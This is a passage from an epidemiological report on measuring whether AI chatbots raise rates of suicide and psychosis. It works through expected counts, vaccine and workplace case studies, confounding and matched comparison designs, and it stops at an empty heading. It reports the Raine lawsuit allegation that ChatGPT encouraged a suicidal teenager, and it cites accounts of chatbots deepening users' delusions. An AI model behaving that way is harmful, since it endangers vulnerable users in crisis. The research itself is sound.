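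A much bigger assumption is that users have the same suicide rate as the world population. Altman did not standardise by age, sex or country. Young children, for example, rarely use ChatGPT and rarely die by suicide. If a quarter of the world's people were too young to do either, users would make up 13% of the remaining population, and the expected count would rise from 1,500 to 2,000. Differences in country and sex could also raise or lower the count.

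Altman also assumed that people use ChatGPT as usual in the week they die, but some may use it far more and others may stop. He added that they "probably talked about it", which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. By OpenAI's figures, 1.2 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, 800 times Altman's estimate of 1,500 users who die each week. A group that large could include every user who died that week, or only a few of them.

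In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. That many people would be about 14% of the world's population, and at the World Health Organization's rate, about 2,000 of them would die by suicide each week. But OpenAI has counted accounts and browser cookies rather than people, and Radar Digital found no reliable estimate of how many people the 1.2 billion represents.

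### Expected cases of psychosis

The usual reference rate for psychosis comes from *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019), a review of 177 studies. It gives a pooled estimate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years among people aged 18 to 64 (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, 800 million users would have about 213,000 new cases a year, or 4,100 a week, even if AI had no effect, and 1.2 billion users would have about 319,000 a year, or 6,100 a week.

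The confidence interval makes these totals look more certain than they are. Jongsma and colleagues emphasize the wide variation in rates rather than the pooled figure. The rates by age in the table come from one of the studies they reviewed, *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, which found 2,774 people with a first episode in 17 areas of Europe and Brazil.

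| Reference rate | New cases per 100,000 person-years | Expected cases a year among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate | 26.6 | 319,000 |
| Lowest area (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 76,000 |
| Highest estimate (a US study) | 90.0 | 1,080,000 |
| Ages 18–24 | 44.2 | 530,000 |
| Ages 60–64 | 5.5 | 66,000 |

Men also had 1.44 times the rate of women. Young people have about eight times the rate of people in their early sixties, so nobody can choose sensibly between these rows unless OpenAI publishes its users' ages. Knowing the users' countries would be of limited help, because 79% of the 177 studies took place in Europe and only two in Africa.

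Part of the variation comes from how researchers find cases. For psychotic illnesses other than those tied to depression or mania, Jongsma and colleagues give a pooled rate of 17.4 in studies that counted people when they first reached a service, and 90.9 in studies based on registers covering a whole health system. Many of the register studies are Scandinavian, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between countries. But a team that looked up chatbot users in such a register and took its reference rate from a first-contact study could report a ratio of about 5 for a chatbot that had no effect on risk. If the team instead counted users at first contact and took its reference rate from a register study, a fourfold increase in risk could give a ratio below 1.

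Ignoring user growth causes a smaller error. ChatGPT went from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 700 million at the end of July and, as CTV News reports, 900 million in late February 2026. If it grew steadily between those dates, users accumulated about 700 million person-years over the twelve months, which gives about 186,000 expected cases. Multiplying the rate by the final 900 million gives 239,000, which is nearly 30% too many.

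### Why lawsuits and news stories can't be the observed count

Critics and defenders of chatbots can both misuse these totals. A critic might describe the 6,100 people a week as harmed by AI, although that is the number expected if AI has no effect. A defender might compare the only 36 cases of psychiatric harm found in a review of press coverage with the 319,000 expected cases of psychosis, and conclude that the problem is tiny.

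The defender's comparison fails because the expected count includes every new case among users, whether or not anyone connected it with a chatbot. Only an unknown fraction of cases becomes a lawsuit or a news story, so dividing the number of listed cases by the expected count gives a meaningless result.

The list and the expected count also describe different events. A man who asks ChatGPT for a recipe on Monday and enters hospital with psychosis on Thursday is counted in that week's 6,100, although the chatbot had no part in his illness. Nobody would sue over a case like his. The allegations in the lawsuit over Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, are much more specific. PolitiFact quotes a message in which ChatGPT told him that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was still listening, still his friend. He died seven months later, and his parents say ChatGPT was his "suicide coach".

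A large expected count therefore doesn't settle whether a chatbot contributed to a death like Raine's. Altman's figure of 1,500 would be the same whatever users discussed with ChatGPT, so it can't show how many of those who died had conversations like Raine's. A transcript can show that a chatbot was involved, but it is harder to tell whether the person would have lived without it, since some people who confide a suicidal plan to a chatbot would have died anyway.

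A usable observed count must include every case in a defined group of users. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to have their chatbot accounts linked to their hospital records, but they would need a great many. At the pooled rate, 100,000 people followed for a year would have about 27 new cases of psychosis. If exactly 27 occurred, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases would run from 0.7 to 1.5.

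Small increases would be far harder to detect. Scott Alexander's survey of his readers gave a strict estimate of 1 case of AI psychosis per 100,000 people a year. If all of those were extra cases, they would raise the rate from 26.6 to 27.6, a ratio of 1.04. A study would need about 20 million person-years to have a good chance of detecting that increase, and the uncertainty in the reference rate is several times larger than the increase itself. Yet among 1.2 billion users, the same increase would mean 12,000 more people a year with a psychotic illness. An observed-to-expected study could therefore rule out a doubling of psychosis among chatbot users fairly easily, but it couldn't show that chatbots cause no cases.

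### RotaShield: a harm below the expected count

In 1999, American health officials had fewer case reports for the vaccine RotaShield than the expected count, even though the vaccine was causing harm. RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and vomiting in young children. In trials before its approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one section of the bowel folds into the next. The difference could easily have been chance, but it was enough for the package insert to mention the condition and for the government's vaccine advisers to recommend watching for it.

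Doctors, parents and manufacturers report suspected vaccine reactions to a US system called VAERS. By 7 July 1999 it had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). To estimate how many cases would have occurred without the vaccine, the CDC used New York hospital records from 1991 to 1997, before the vaccine existed, which gave a rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June 1999. Counting one week after each dose gives about 28,750 infant-years, in which 14.7 cases would be expected at the New York rate. The CDC gave a range of 14 to 16.

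Of the reported infants vaccinated by then, 11 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.75, with a Poisson interval from about 0.4 to 1.3, so at face value the vaccine looked harmless.

The hospital records covered nearly every case, but doctors and parents report only some of the cases they see, so the true number could have been much higher than 11. The CDC therefore looked at two places where researchers had searched for all cases: the Kaiser Permanente health system in northern California and the state of Minnesota.

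| Week after a dose | Infant-years (approximate) | Cases | Rate per 100,000 infant-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to VAERS | 28,750 | 11 | 38 |
| Kaiser Permanente | 319 | 1 | 314 |
| Minnesota | 1,025 | 3 | 292 |
| New York infants before the vaccine, for comparison | | | 51 |

The complete counts from Kaiser and Minnesota both gave a rate about six times New York's, but they included very few cases. Kaiser's rate was based on a single infant, and its age-adjusted relative risk was 5.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. The agency called the evidence inconclusive but recommended postponing vaccination until November, partly because the rotavirus season was still months away and waiting would do little harm. If Minnesota's rate held across the country, about 84 infants had become ill in the week after a dose, and VAERS had received reports of roughly one in eight of them.

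The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. A large case-control study published in 2001 confirmed the vaccine's link to intussusception. Such studies compare how many people with a disease, and how many similar people without it, had been exposed beforehand. The odds of having received a first dose 3 to 14 days earlier were about 22 times as high for infants with intussusception as for those without it. Because the disease is rare, this odds ratio means that the risk 3 to 14 days after a first dose was roughly 22 times the usual risk.

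The ratio was so much higher than Kaiser's or Minnesota's partly because it covered only the first dose. Thirteen of the 15 infants in the original reports fell ill after their first dose, but the expected count covered the week after any of the three doses, which diluted the effect. The expected count also used one rate for the whole first year of life, although intussusception is most common at about five to seven months and the infants in the reports had a median age of three months. A count standardised by age might well have been lower than 14.

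Although the relative risk was so large, the vaccine caused only about one extra case per 10,000 infants, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Later surveillance of the two vaccines that replaced it found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants, an increase that large trials had not detected.

If investigators can estimate the share of cases that people report, they can correct for it:

corrected ratio = (reported cases ÷ share of cases reported) ÷ expected cases.

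For RotaShield, VAERS received 11 reports against 14.7 expected cases, which could have ruled out an excess only if people had reported at least three-quarters of all cases. If they reported one in eight, the corrected ratio of actual to expected cases is about 6. The uncorrected ratio is more informative when it is high. If VAERS had received 40 confirmed reports, any unreported cases would have meant the problem was even worse.

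With chatbots, any estimate of the share of cases that doctors report is almost pure guesswork. Suppose population rates predict 100,000 new cases of psychosis among a chatbot's users in a year, and their doctors report 20,000 (both figures are invented). If doctors report one case in five, the users had 100,000 cases, as expected, but if doctors report one in ten, the users had 200,000, twice the expected number.

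## How AI users differ from the general population

When we standardise an expected count by age, sex and country, we still assume that a 25-year-old man who uses a chatbot has the same risk as any other 25-year-old man in his country. His risk may be lower or higher. People who use AI for a job or a degree are mostly well enough to work or study, so they would have fewer breakdowns and deaths than average even if the AI had no effect. An expected count based on national rates is then too high, which can hide a harm. Other people start using a chatbot because they are lonely, sleepless or already ill. Their risk was above average before they started, so the expected count is too low and a harmless chatbot will look dangerous.

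In a hypothetical country with a million chatbot users and a million non-users, 20% of users have a psychiatric history, compared with 5% of non-users. The chatbot has no effect on anyone.

| Invented figures | People | Cases per 100,000 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a psychiatric history | 200,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Users without one | 800,000 | 10 | 80 |
| Non-users with a psychiatric history | 50,000 | 200 | 100 |
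| Non-users without one | 950,000 | 10 | 95 |

The users have 480 cases and the non-users 195, a crude rate ratio of 2.5, although the ratio within each group is 1. The false ratio depends on three numbers:

false ratio = [1 + u(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + n(k − 1)],

where u and n are the shares of users and non-users with a psychiatric history, and k is how many times higher their risk is (here 20). However large k becomes, the result can't exceed u ÷ n, which is 4 in this example. If researchers found a ratio of 6, a difference in psychiatric history could not be the whole explanation.

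Now suppose that no users had a psychiatric history and that the chatbot doubled their risk. The users would have 200 cases and the non-users 195, so almost nobody would suspect a problem.

### The healthy worker effect

Occupational epidemiologists have long had to compare workers with populations that are less healthy. In 1885 William Ogle noticed that men in physically demanding occupations died at lower rates than men in easier ones or men without work, because some occupations attract strong people and repel weak ones. According to Shah's *Healthy worker effect phenomenon* (2009), the epidemiologist A. J. McMichael named this the healthy worker effect in the 1970s, and its usual size is 20–30%. In *The healthy worker effect in US chemical industry workers*, Burns, Bodner and colleagues found that 114,683 employees had 79% of the deaths that national rates predicted. At that level, a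 factory could raise its workers' death rate by a quarter and the rate would still be no higher than the national one.

Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, measured the effect among Danish electricians. They chose electricians because the trade has no generally acknowledged occupational disease, so any difference from other men should come mainly from who does the job. Compared with men outside the trade, men who were working as electricians at the start of the study and again two years later had 0.60 times the death rate, while those who were no longer electricians two years later had 1.90 times the death rate. Electrical work can hardly explain both differences. Illness had pushed men out of the trade, and those who went on long-term sick leave were about 16 times as likely to die in the following year as those who kept working.

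Two processes produce this pattern. In what epidemiologists call the healthy hire effect, employers turn away applicants who are obviously ill, and some ill people never apply. In the healthy worker survivor effect, workers whose health later declines cut their hours, change jobs or stop working, which leaves a healthier group behind.

The hire effect fades with time, because a person who was fit at 25 may not be fit at 60. In *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014*, the observed-to-expected ratio for deaths was 0.60 when follow-up ended in 2004 and 0.64 after ten more years. For the Danish electricians, the gap disappeared when Thygesen and colleagues counted only deaths that occurred at least three years after the recorded employment. The survivor effect, by contrast, grows the longer people stay in a job, because those who remain have had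 more chances to leave.

The healthy worker effect is strong for heart and lung disease, weak for cancer, and larger in jobs that require more qualifications, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a standard 25% to every ratio. Nobody has measured an equivalent effect for AI users. ChatGPT is four years old, so if its early users were unusually healthy, they may still have much of that advantage.

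A better remedy is to compare workers with one another. Shah's example is the British gas workers whom Richard Doll and colleagues studied in the 1960s. The figures are observed deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, so 100 would match the national death rate.

| Exposure to fumes from heated coal | Deaths compared with national rates |
|---|---|
| Heavy | 105 |
| Intermediate | 90 |
| None | 84 |

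The heavily exposed men had an excess of about 25% compared with their unexposed colleagues, but only 5% compared with the whole country, which would be easy to dismiss. Workers in a similar trade can also serve as a comparison group. The electricians' death rate, for example, matched that of Danish carpenters and bricklayers.

Gennaro, Ceppi and colleagues (2008), in *Reanalysis of updated mortality among vinyl and polyvinyl chloride workers*, compared manual workers at a vinyl chloride plant in Porto Marghera, Italy, with the plant's technicians and clerks. They found a significantly higher death rate from all causes among the manual workers. Clerks and manual workers also differ in income and probably in smoking, so the chemical may not account for the whole difference. Comparing workers within one plant removes the effect of the selection they all went through, but not the effects of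 differences between jobs.

It also does not remove the survivor effect. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains that the workers least sensitive to a hazard stay longest and so build up the most exposure, which makes heavy exposure look safer than it is. Adjusting for whether someone still has the job can worsen this bias, because the exposure may itself cause people to leave. *Unstable hours, unequal health*, a study of irregular working hours, followed people whether or not they kept working and counted having to work less for health reasons as a harm.

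The same approach would suit chatbots. A company needs to follow everyone who started using its chatbot. If it studies only accounts still active at the end of the year, it will miss the people who stopped because they went into hospital, and its users will look healthier than they are.

Comparing heavy chatbot users with light ones is riskier than comparing gas workers by their exposure to fumes. Becoming ill did not increase a gas worker's exposure, but a person in trouble can decide to spend all night talking to a chatbot.

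### The Foxconn suicides

In 2010, several young workers killed themselves at Chinese factories belonging to Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles iPhones. That May, Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, replied to a customer that "Foxconn's suicide rate is well below the China average" (*Another Foxconn suicide*, Fortune, 2010).

The Stats Chat blog post *All suicides are tragic* (2011) made the same argument with figures. If all 14 suicides that year had occurred among Foxconn's 300,000 workers in Shenzhen, the rate would be 4.7 per 100,000. Published estimates for China ranged from 6.6 to 30.3, so Foxconn's rate was below the lowest of them.

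The number of deaths and the size of the workforce are both uncertain. *Workers as Machines* (2010), a report by the Hong Kong labour group SACOM, states that 17 workers had died by August, but its list marks four of them as survivors. That leaves 13 deaths, ten of them at Foxconn's two Shenzhen sites. *The foxconn suicides and their media prominence* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2011) also counts 13 deaths, along with 5 attempts, but over the whole year. It lists no case in the first two weeks of January, while SACOM's list begins with a death on 8 January. SACOM also puts the Shenzhen workforce at 420,000, which would lower the rate for 14 deaths to 3.3 per 100,000.

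Of the factors discussed here, only the choice of benchmark changes the result of Jobs's comparison. China Economic Review's *Crunching the suicide statistics at Foxconn* gives a national rate of 13.9 per 100,000, correcting an earlier version that had added the rates for men and women instead of averaging them. Foxconn cited 23, an estimate that was out of date by 2010. *Suicide rates in China, 2004–2014* (Sha, Chang and colleagues, 2018) cites World Health Organization estimates that fell from 19.4 in 2000 to 7.8 in 2012.

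| Benchmark | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected among 300,000 | 14 deaths ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn's figure for China | 23 | 69 | 0.2 |
| China Economic Review's figure | 13.9 | 42 | 0.3 |
| World Health Organization, 2012 | 7.8 | 23 | 0.6 |
| Stats Chat's lowest estimate | 6.6 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Chinese university students, high estimate | 4 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chinese university students, low estimate | 2 | 6 | 2.3 |

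China Economic Review took the student figures from a psychology professor it quoted. They were the closest it could find to a rate for young people. Everyone on SACOM's list was in their teens or twenties, while many suicides in China were among old people and women in the countryside. Sha and colleagues found that the suicide rate rose by about 29% with each five-year age group and was nearly twice as high in rural areas as in cities. A national average therefore seems much too high to use as a comparison for young factory workers.

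Students, though, have very different prospects from migrant workers. *The long-term changing patterns of suicide mortality in China*, which covers 1987 to 2020, also identifies people aged 20 to 24 as a high-risk group alongside the elderly, and reports a substantially higher risk for young people in the countryside than for those in cities. Most of Foxconn's workers had grown up in the countryside, so the right benchmark might be well above 4.

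The national rate also includes people too ill to work. Foxconn gave applicants a health check, and about half its Shenzhen workers had been there for less than six months, so the hire effect was probably near its strongest. A manager put turnover among ordinary workers at 5% a month, which is 21,000 departures in a workforce of 420,000. If one of them left in despair and died at home, the death would count towards China's rate but not Foxconn's.

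Some deaths among current employees may also be missing, because Cheng and colleagues found their cases in news reports. All but one of the 18 were jumps from a height, which are hard to conceal. A death in a rented room or a distant village would have been less likely to make the news. China's mortality surveillance also misses deaths, but it doesn't depend on press interest. As with RotaShield, the observed count was probably less complete than the data used to calculate the expected count.

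An annual rate also doesn't show when the deaths happened. China Economic Review pointed out that six people had died in May alone, which would be 24 per 100,000 if it continued for a year. Picking the worst month afterwards exaggerates the danger. At a benchmark of 8 per 100,000, a workforce of 300,000 would average two suicides a month, and by chance would have six or more in about one month in 60. Roughly one such workforce in five or six would have a month that bad within a year. At a benchmark of 4, six or more suicides would occur in only about one month in 1,700.

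Cheng and colleagues avoided choosing a month by testing whether the 18 cases were spread evenly over the year. The cases were clustered (P = 0.002), mostly between mid-March and the end of May. Another case was also more likely three days after a previous one and three days after coverage in Beijing newspapers. This evidence is weak because they tested 25 possible influences on 18 events, and a few would probably have looked significant by chance. The clustering is more convincing. Workers may have been copying one another, or something may have become worse at the factories that spring, and either explanation is compatible with an annual rate below the national average.

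So the low rate was poor evidence that Foxconn was safe, and the deaths alone didn't prove that working there raised the risk. Workers of the same age at other factories, including those who had quit, would have made a better comparison, but they might have been at higher risk too. China Economic Review cites a claim by the campaign group China Labor Watch that suicides in the surrounding manufacturing region, excluding Foxconn's, had more than doubled in a year. If long hours were harming workers everywhere, comparing one factory with another would have made each look normal, just as comparing celecoxib with diclofenac made celecoxib look normal.

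### Choosing a treatment

Like AI users, patients often select themselves. For years, observational studies found that women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease than women who did not, often at least 40% less. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, reported about 29% more heart disease among women assigned to the hormones. Women who chose hormones tended to be richer, slimmer and more active, so they would probably have had healthier hearts anyway. Selection may not explain the whole disagreement, because many women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, while most users in the observational studies started near it.

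People with severe acne differ from the general population in the opposite direction. Doctors treat severe acne with isotretinoin. Between 1982 and August 2004, the FDA received 4,992 reports of psychiatric side effects from the drug, including 192 suicide attempts, according to *Isotretinoin and psychopathology*. But severe acne can itself make people miserable. Epidemiologists call it confounding by indication when people take a treatment because of a problem that also raises their risk of the harm under study, or because of an early form of that harm.

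Jokinen, Alfredsson and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide attempts are associated with both acne and treatment with isotretinoin*, accounted for differences between patients and the general population by looking at the same patients before they took the drug. They linked the records of 5,756 Swedes who received isotretinoin in the 1980s to hospital and death registers, then divided the number of suicide attempts by the number expected for people of the same age and sex in the same year.

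| Period | All attempts (95% interval) | First attempts only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Year before treatment | 1.57 (0.86–2.63) | 1.36 (0.65–2.50) |
| During treatment and six months after | 1.78 (1.04–2.85) | 1.93 (1.08–3.18) |

Without the figures for the year before treatment, the study would have shown a 78% excess among people taking the drug, with an interval that excludes 1. Most of that excess seems to have existed before they started taking it. According to a summary from Karolinska Institutet (2010), attempts had been increasing for one to three years before treatment.

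Jokinen and colleagues concluded that they could not establish an additional risk from the drug, but they did not show that there was none. For first attempts the ratio rose from 1.36 to 1.93, with intervals wide enough to be consistent with either no effect or a substantial one. They estimated that if the drug was responsible, it caused one extra first attempt for every 2,300 six-month treatments.

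The figures for the year before treatment may also be too low. Anyone who died by suicide before starting treatment never entered the study, and a doctor might have withheld the drug from a patient who had just made an attempt. Both effects would make the patients look healthier before treatment than people with severe acne generally are.

Later evidence is mostly reassuring. *Risk of Suicide and Psychiatric Disorders Among Isotretinoin Users* pooled 24 studies with about 1.6 million participants and found no increase in relative risk. Suicide attempts were somewhat less common two to four years after treatment. Clearer skin could explain that, but doctors who had heard the warnings may also have steered patients with a psychiatric history towards other drugs. In that case the selection would have reversed, leaving isotretinoin users healthier than other people with bad acne.

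Chatbot companies could cause a similar reversal. If a company blocks or redirects users who show signs of crisis, the remaining users will look healthier the following year, even if the chatbot is no safer.

### Who uses chatbots and why

In OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use, people under 26 sent nearly half the messages from adults who stated their age. Most messages were about writing, information and practical advice, and only about 2% concerned relationships or personal reflection. The mix of users also changed quickly, from about 80% with typically masculine first names soon after the launch to slightly more than half with typically feminine ones by mid-2025. A correction based on users in 2023 would therefore be wrong for users in 2026.

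Both distortions can occur in the same group. At their German psychotherapy clinic, Diel and colleagues compared patients who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health with patients who had not.

| Patients at the German clinic | Consulted a chatbot | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 34.9 | 43.7 |
| Female | 80.8% | 65.0% |
| University degree | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| In education | 20.1% | 5.8% |
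| Unemployed | 20.7% | 14.3% |
| Living with a partner | 20.1% | 31.7% |

More education usually goes with better health, while unemployment and living without a partner usually go with worse health. Adjusting only for education could make the comparison less accurate, because the difference in education may have been partly offsetting the differences in employment and partnership. Some of the differences also come from age. Diel and colleagues found that chatbot use was more common among patients with eating disorders. That link weakened after they adjusted for age, whereas the link with anxiety disorders persisted. The study can't show how chatbot users compare with people outside the clinic.

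The most relevant survey for psychosis is Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. In July 2025, they gave Americans aged 18 to 25 a standard screening questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as odd beliefs or fleeting hallucinations, and the distress these caused. Of the 952 people in the final sample, 28% scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. A score this high is a reason for a clinical assessment but is not a diagnosis, and most of these people will never develop a psychotic disorder.

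People at elevated risk were about as likely as others to have tried generative AI (90% versus 88%). But among those who had tried it, 22% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to use it for emotional support and to regard it as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

Confounding seems to depend heavily on which users a study compares. In the sample, people who had used AI and people who never had reported almost the same average distress, so a comparison between them might not be badly confounded by psychosis risk. But only 106 people had never used AI, and people who avoid AI while answering online surveys for money may be unusual in other ways. As AI use approaches 100%, the remaining non-users will probably become even more unusual.

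Comparing frequent users with less frequent users is more likely to mislead. In Buck and Maheux's data, about 47% of people who used AI several times a day were at elevated risk, against 26% of less frequent users. Suppose people at elevated risk are ten times as likely as others to have a psychotic episode (an invented figure). By the formula above, the most frequent users would then have about 1.6 times the rate of less frequent users even if AI had no effect. A larger multiplier than ten would raise that ratio, but only to about 1.8 (47 ÷ 26). Loneliness, drug use and lack of sleep could raise it further.

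Surveys have found a similar pattern for depression. In 2026 a large US survey led by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis linked daily use of generative AI to more depressive symptoms. It measured use and symptoms at the same time, as Buck and Maheux did, so it can't show which came first. Some users now at elevated risk may have been at low risk before they started using a chatbot.

### When illness comes before heavy use

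Reverse causation means that the supposed effect came first. Psychotic disorders often begin with months or years of milder symptoms, which Buck and Maheux say typically appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties. A young man in this early stage may sleep badly, avoid his friends and become absorbed in a theory that nobody else wants to discuss. He can discuss it with a chatbot at any hour, for as long as he likes. His chatbot use rises because he is becoming ill, but because it rises before he is diagnosed, it looks like the cause.

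Excluding people with a psychiatric history can reduce confounding by an earlier illness, but it won't remove reverse causation, because a new illness can itself lead someone to use AI. Reverse causation could also account for some of the first-episode cases at Vanderbilt.

A few people changing their habits can produce a very large false ratio. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 young adults, 10,000 use a chatbot heavily, and the chatbot has no effect. During the year, 5 heavy users and 45 other people develop psychosis. Early symptoms lead 20 of those 45 to become heavy users in the month before diagnosis.

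| Invented figures | Cases among heavy users | Cases among others | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use recorded a year before diagnosis | 5 of 10,000 | 45 of 90,000 | 1 |
| Use recorded in the month before diagnosis | 25 of 10,020 | 25 of 89,980 | 9 |

Researchers can guard against this by ignoring exposure during a set period before the illness, called a lag. The autoworker study used a lag of 21 years, which is reasonable for cancers that take decades to develop. A long lag is much less suitable for chatbots. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes users who drifted into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If a chatbot can do harm that fast, ignoring the six months before diagnosis would remove the real effect along with the false one.

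Chatbot use and illness can also reinforce each other. Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, disrupted sleep and social withdrawal as possible harms of chatbots, but add that all three may come before a marked deterioration. If delusions and lost sleep worsen each other, as in the loop Astral Codex Ten describes, neither a rate ratio of 9 nor one of 1 would measure the chatbot's effect.

To work out whether use or symptoms came first, researchers need dated records of both, beginning before either became severe. Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate their transcripts and consent to linking them to health records, including admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers could then check doctors' notes to see whether somebody was sleeping badly or hearing voices before use increased. They also need such records to match users with similar non-users.

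## Building a matched comparison group

Before matching anyone, researchers should write down the experiment they would run if they could decide who used the chatbot. Epidemiologists call this imaginary experiment the target trial, and they call imitating it with existing records target trial emulation. The plan for a study of chatbots and psychosis might look like this.

| Part of the plan | In the trial | In the records |
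|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults aged 18 to 35 with no psychotic illness and no chatbot use in the past year | People who meet the same rules |
| What they start | A chatbot or a meditation app | The same, by their own choice |
| Assignment | At random | Adjustment for earlier differences between the groups |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The day each person first used either product |
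| Outcome | First hospital treatment for psychosis within a year | The same diagnosis in hospital records |
| Comparison | Everyone counts in the assigned group, even after quitting | Everyone counts in the group they started in |

A study based on records can copy every part of a randomized trial except the random assignment, but researchers often get the other parts wrong. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias because eligibility, the start of treatment and the start of follow-up did not line up. A written plan helps prevent such mistakes, but it doesn't remove confounding.

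### When to start counting

The hormone studies that seemed to show protection against heart disease had a problem besides the users' healthier lives. One study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not. Women who had heart trouble soon after starting hormones were less likely to be among the current users, so the remaining users looked healthier. When other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women starting hormones with women not starting them, they found an increased risk similar to the one in the randomised trial, as Hansford and colleagues describe.

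A study of people who have used ChatGPT since 2023 would have the same problem. The usual remedy is to study new users. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers require each person to have gone without the product for a period, often a year, before starting it. They describe each person's health using records that go back at least that long before the start.

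Even a study of new users can go wrong if researchers sort people by what they do later. Suppose 20,000 people sign up for a chatbot that has no effect on anyone, and 20 of them have a breakdown each month. Anyone who has a breakdown stops using the chatbot. Otherwise, half would quit within weeks and half would carry on all year. The researchers define "regular users" as those still active after six months, but count breakdowns from the day of sign-up.

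| Invented figures | People | Breakdowns in the first six months | Breakdowns in the next six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 9,940 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 10,060 | 120 | 60 | 180 |

Sixty people who would have been regular users had a breakdown first and were counted in the other group, so regular use appears to prevent two-thirds of breakdowns. Epidemiologists call the first six months immortal time, because by definition nobody in the regular group could have had the outcome then. In a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that Hansford and colleagues cite, an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. When the researchers copied the design of a real trial, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the trial's result.

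One solution is to start counting for both groups at six months, among people who have not yet had a breakdown. That gives the correct ratio of 1 here, but it would miss any harm the chatbot caused in the first six months. Another solution is to copy each person's record into both groups at sign-up and stop counting a copy once the person breaks that group's rule. Researchers then give extra weight to the remaining copies of similar people to make up for the ones they dropped.

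People who never start using a chatbot have no start date, so researchers have to assign them one. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes pairing each new user with an eligible person who has not started by the new user's start date, and following both from that date. Researchers can also repeat the comparison every month and pool the results.

### Making the groups alike

An active comparator, a different product that people start for a similar reason, removes some confounding before the researchers adjust for anything. Its new users were also looking for help, and they have their own start date. If no such product exists, Her and colleagues suggest an inactive comparator, a product that doesn't affect the outcome and that people don't start because of anything that affects it. In a study of chatbots, this might be a language-learning app. Its new users would resemble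 chatbot users in their taste for new software, but probably not in their distress.

Researchers can then match people on their recorded characteristics. Exact matches are rare when there are dozens of characteristics, so researchers often calculate a propensity score, which is each person's estimated probability of starting the product given their age, diagnoses, medication and so on. They can pair users and non-users with similar scores, or use the scores to weight everyone.

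In the invented town from this report's first table, 80% of people with insomnia used the chatbot, compared with 40% of everyone else, so their scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Each user gets a weight of 1 ÷ the score, and each non-user gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 − the score). The 24 cases among users with insomnia therefore count as 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30, and the 6 among other users count as 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15. Among non-users, the 6 cases with insomnia count as 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30, and the 9 others count as 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15. Each group now has 45 weighted cases among 20,000 weighted people, so the rate ratio is 1 instead of the false 2.

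Matching on more variables is not always safer. Suppose 10,000 people start using a chatbot and 10,000 start using something else, and the two groups are equally lonely on the first day. Suppose also that using the chatbot makes people lonelier, and that lonelier people have more crises. Matching the groups on loneliness measured later would then hide harm that the chatbot caused.

| Invented figures, after six months | Chatbot group | Crises | Comparison group | Crises | Rate ratio |
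|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 4,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Not lonely | 6,000 | 12 | 8,000 | 16 | 1 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 52 | 10,000 | 36 | 1.44 |

The chatbot caused 16 extra crises, but a researcher who adjusted for loneliness at six months would conclude that it had no effect. This error, called over-adjustment, occurs because the chatbot does harm partly by making users lonelier, and the adjustment removes that harm from the estimate. Loneliness on the first day still belongs in the analysis because it may affect both use and crises.

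Over-adjustment can also exaggerate a harm or make one appear where there is none, as the title of *Not always towards the null* suggests. Besides steps between cause and effect, the paper lists three kinds of variable to avoid adjusting for: common effects of the exposure and the outcome, causes of the exposure that affect the outcome in no other way, and consequences of the outcome. Hospital admission could be a common effect if doctors admit some people because of alarming chats and others because of psychosis. Comparing only inpatients might then understate how common psychosis is among chatbot users relative to non-users. Many researchers still adjust for whatever they have. In one review the paper cites, about 7 in 10 studies of multiple risk factors adjusted every factor for all the others.

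### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

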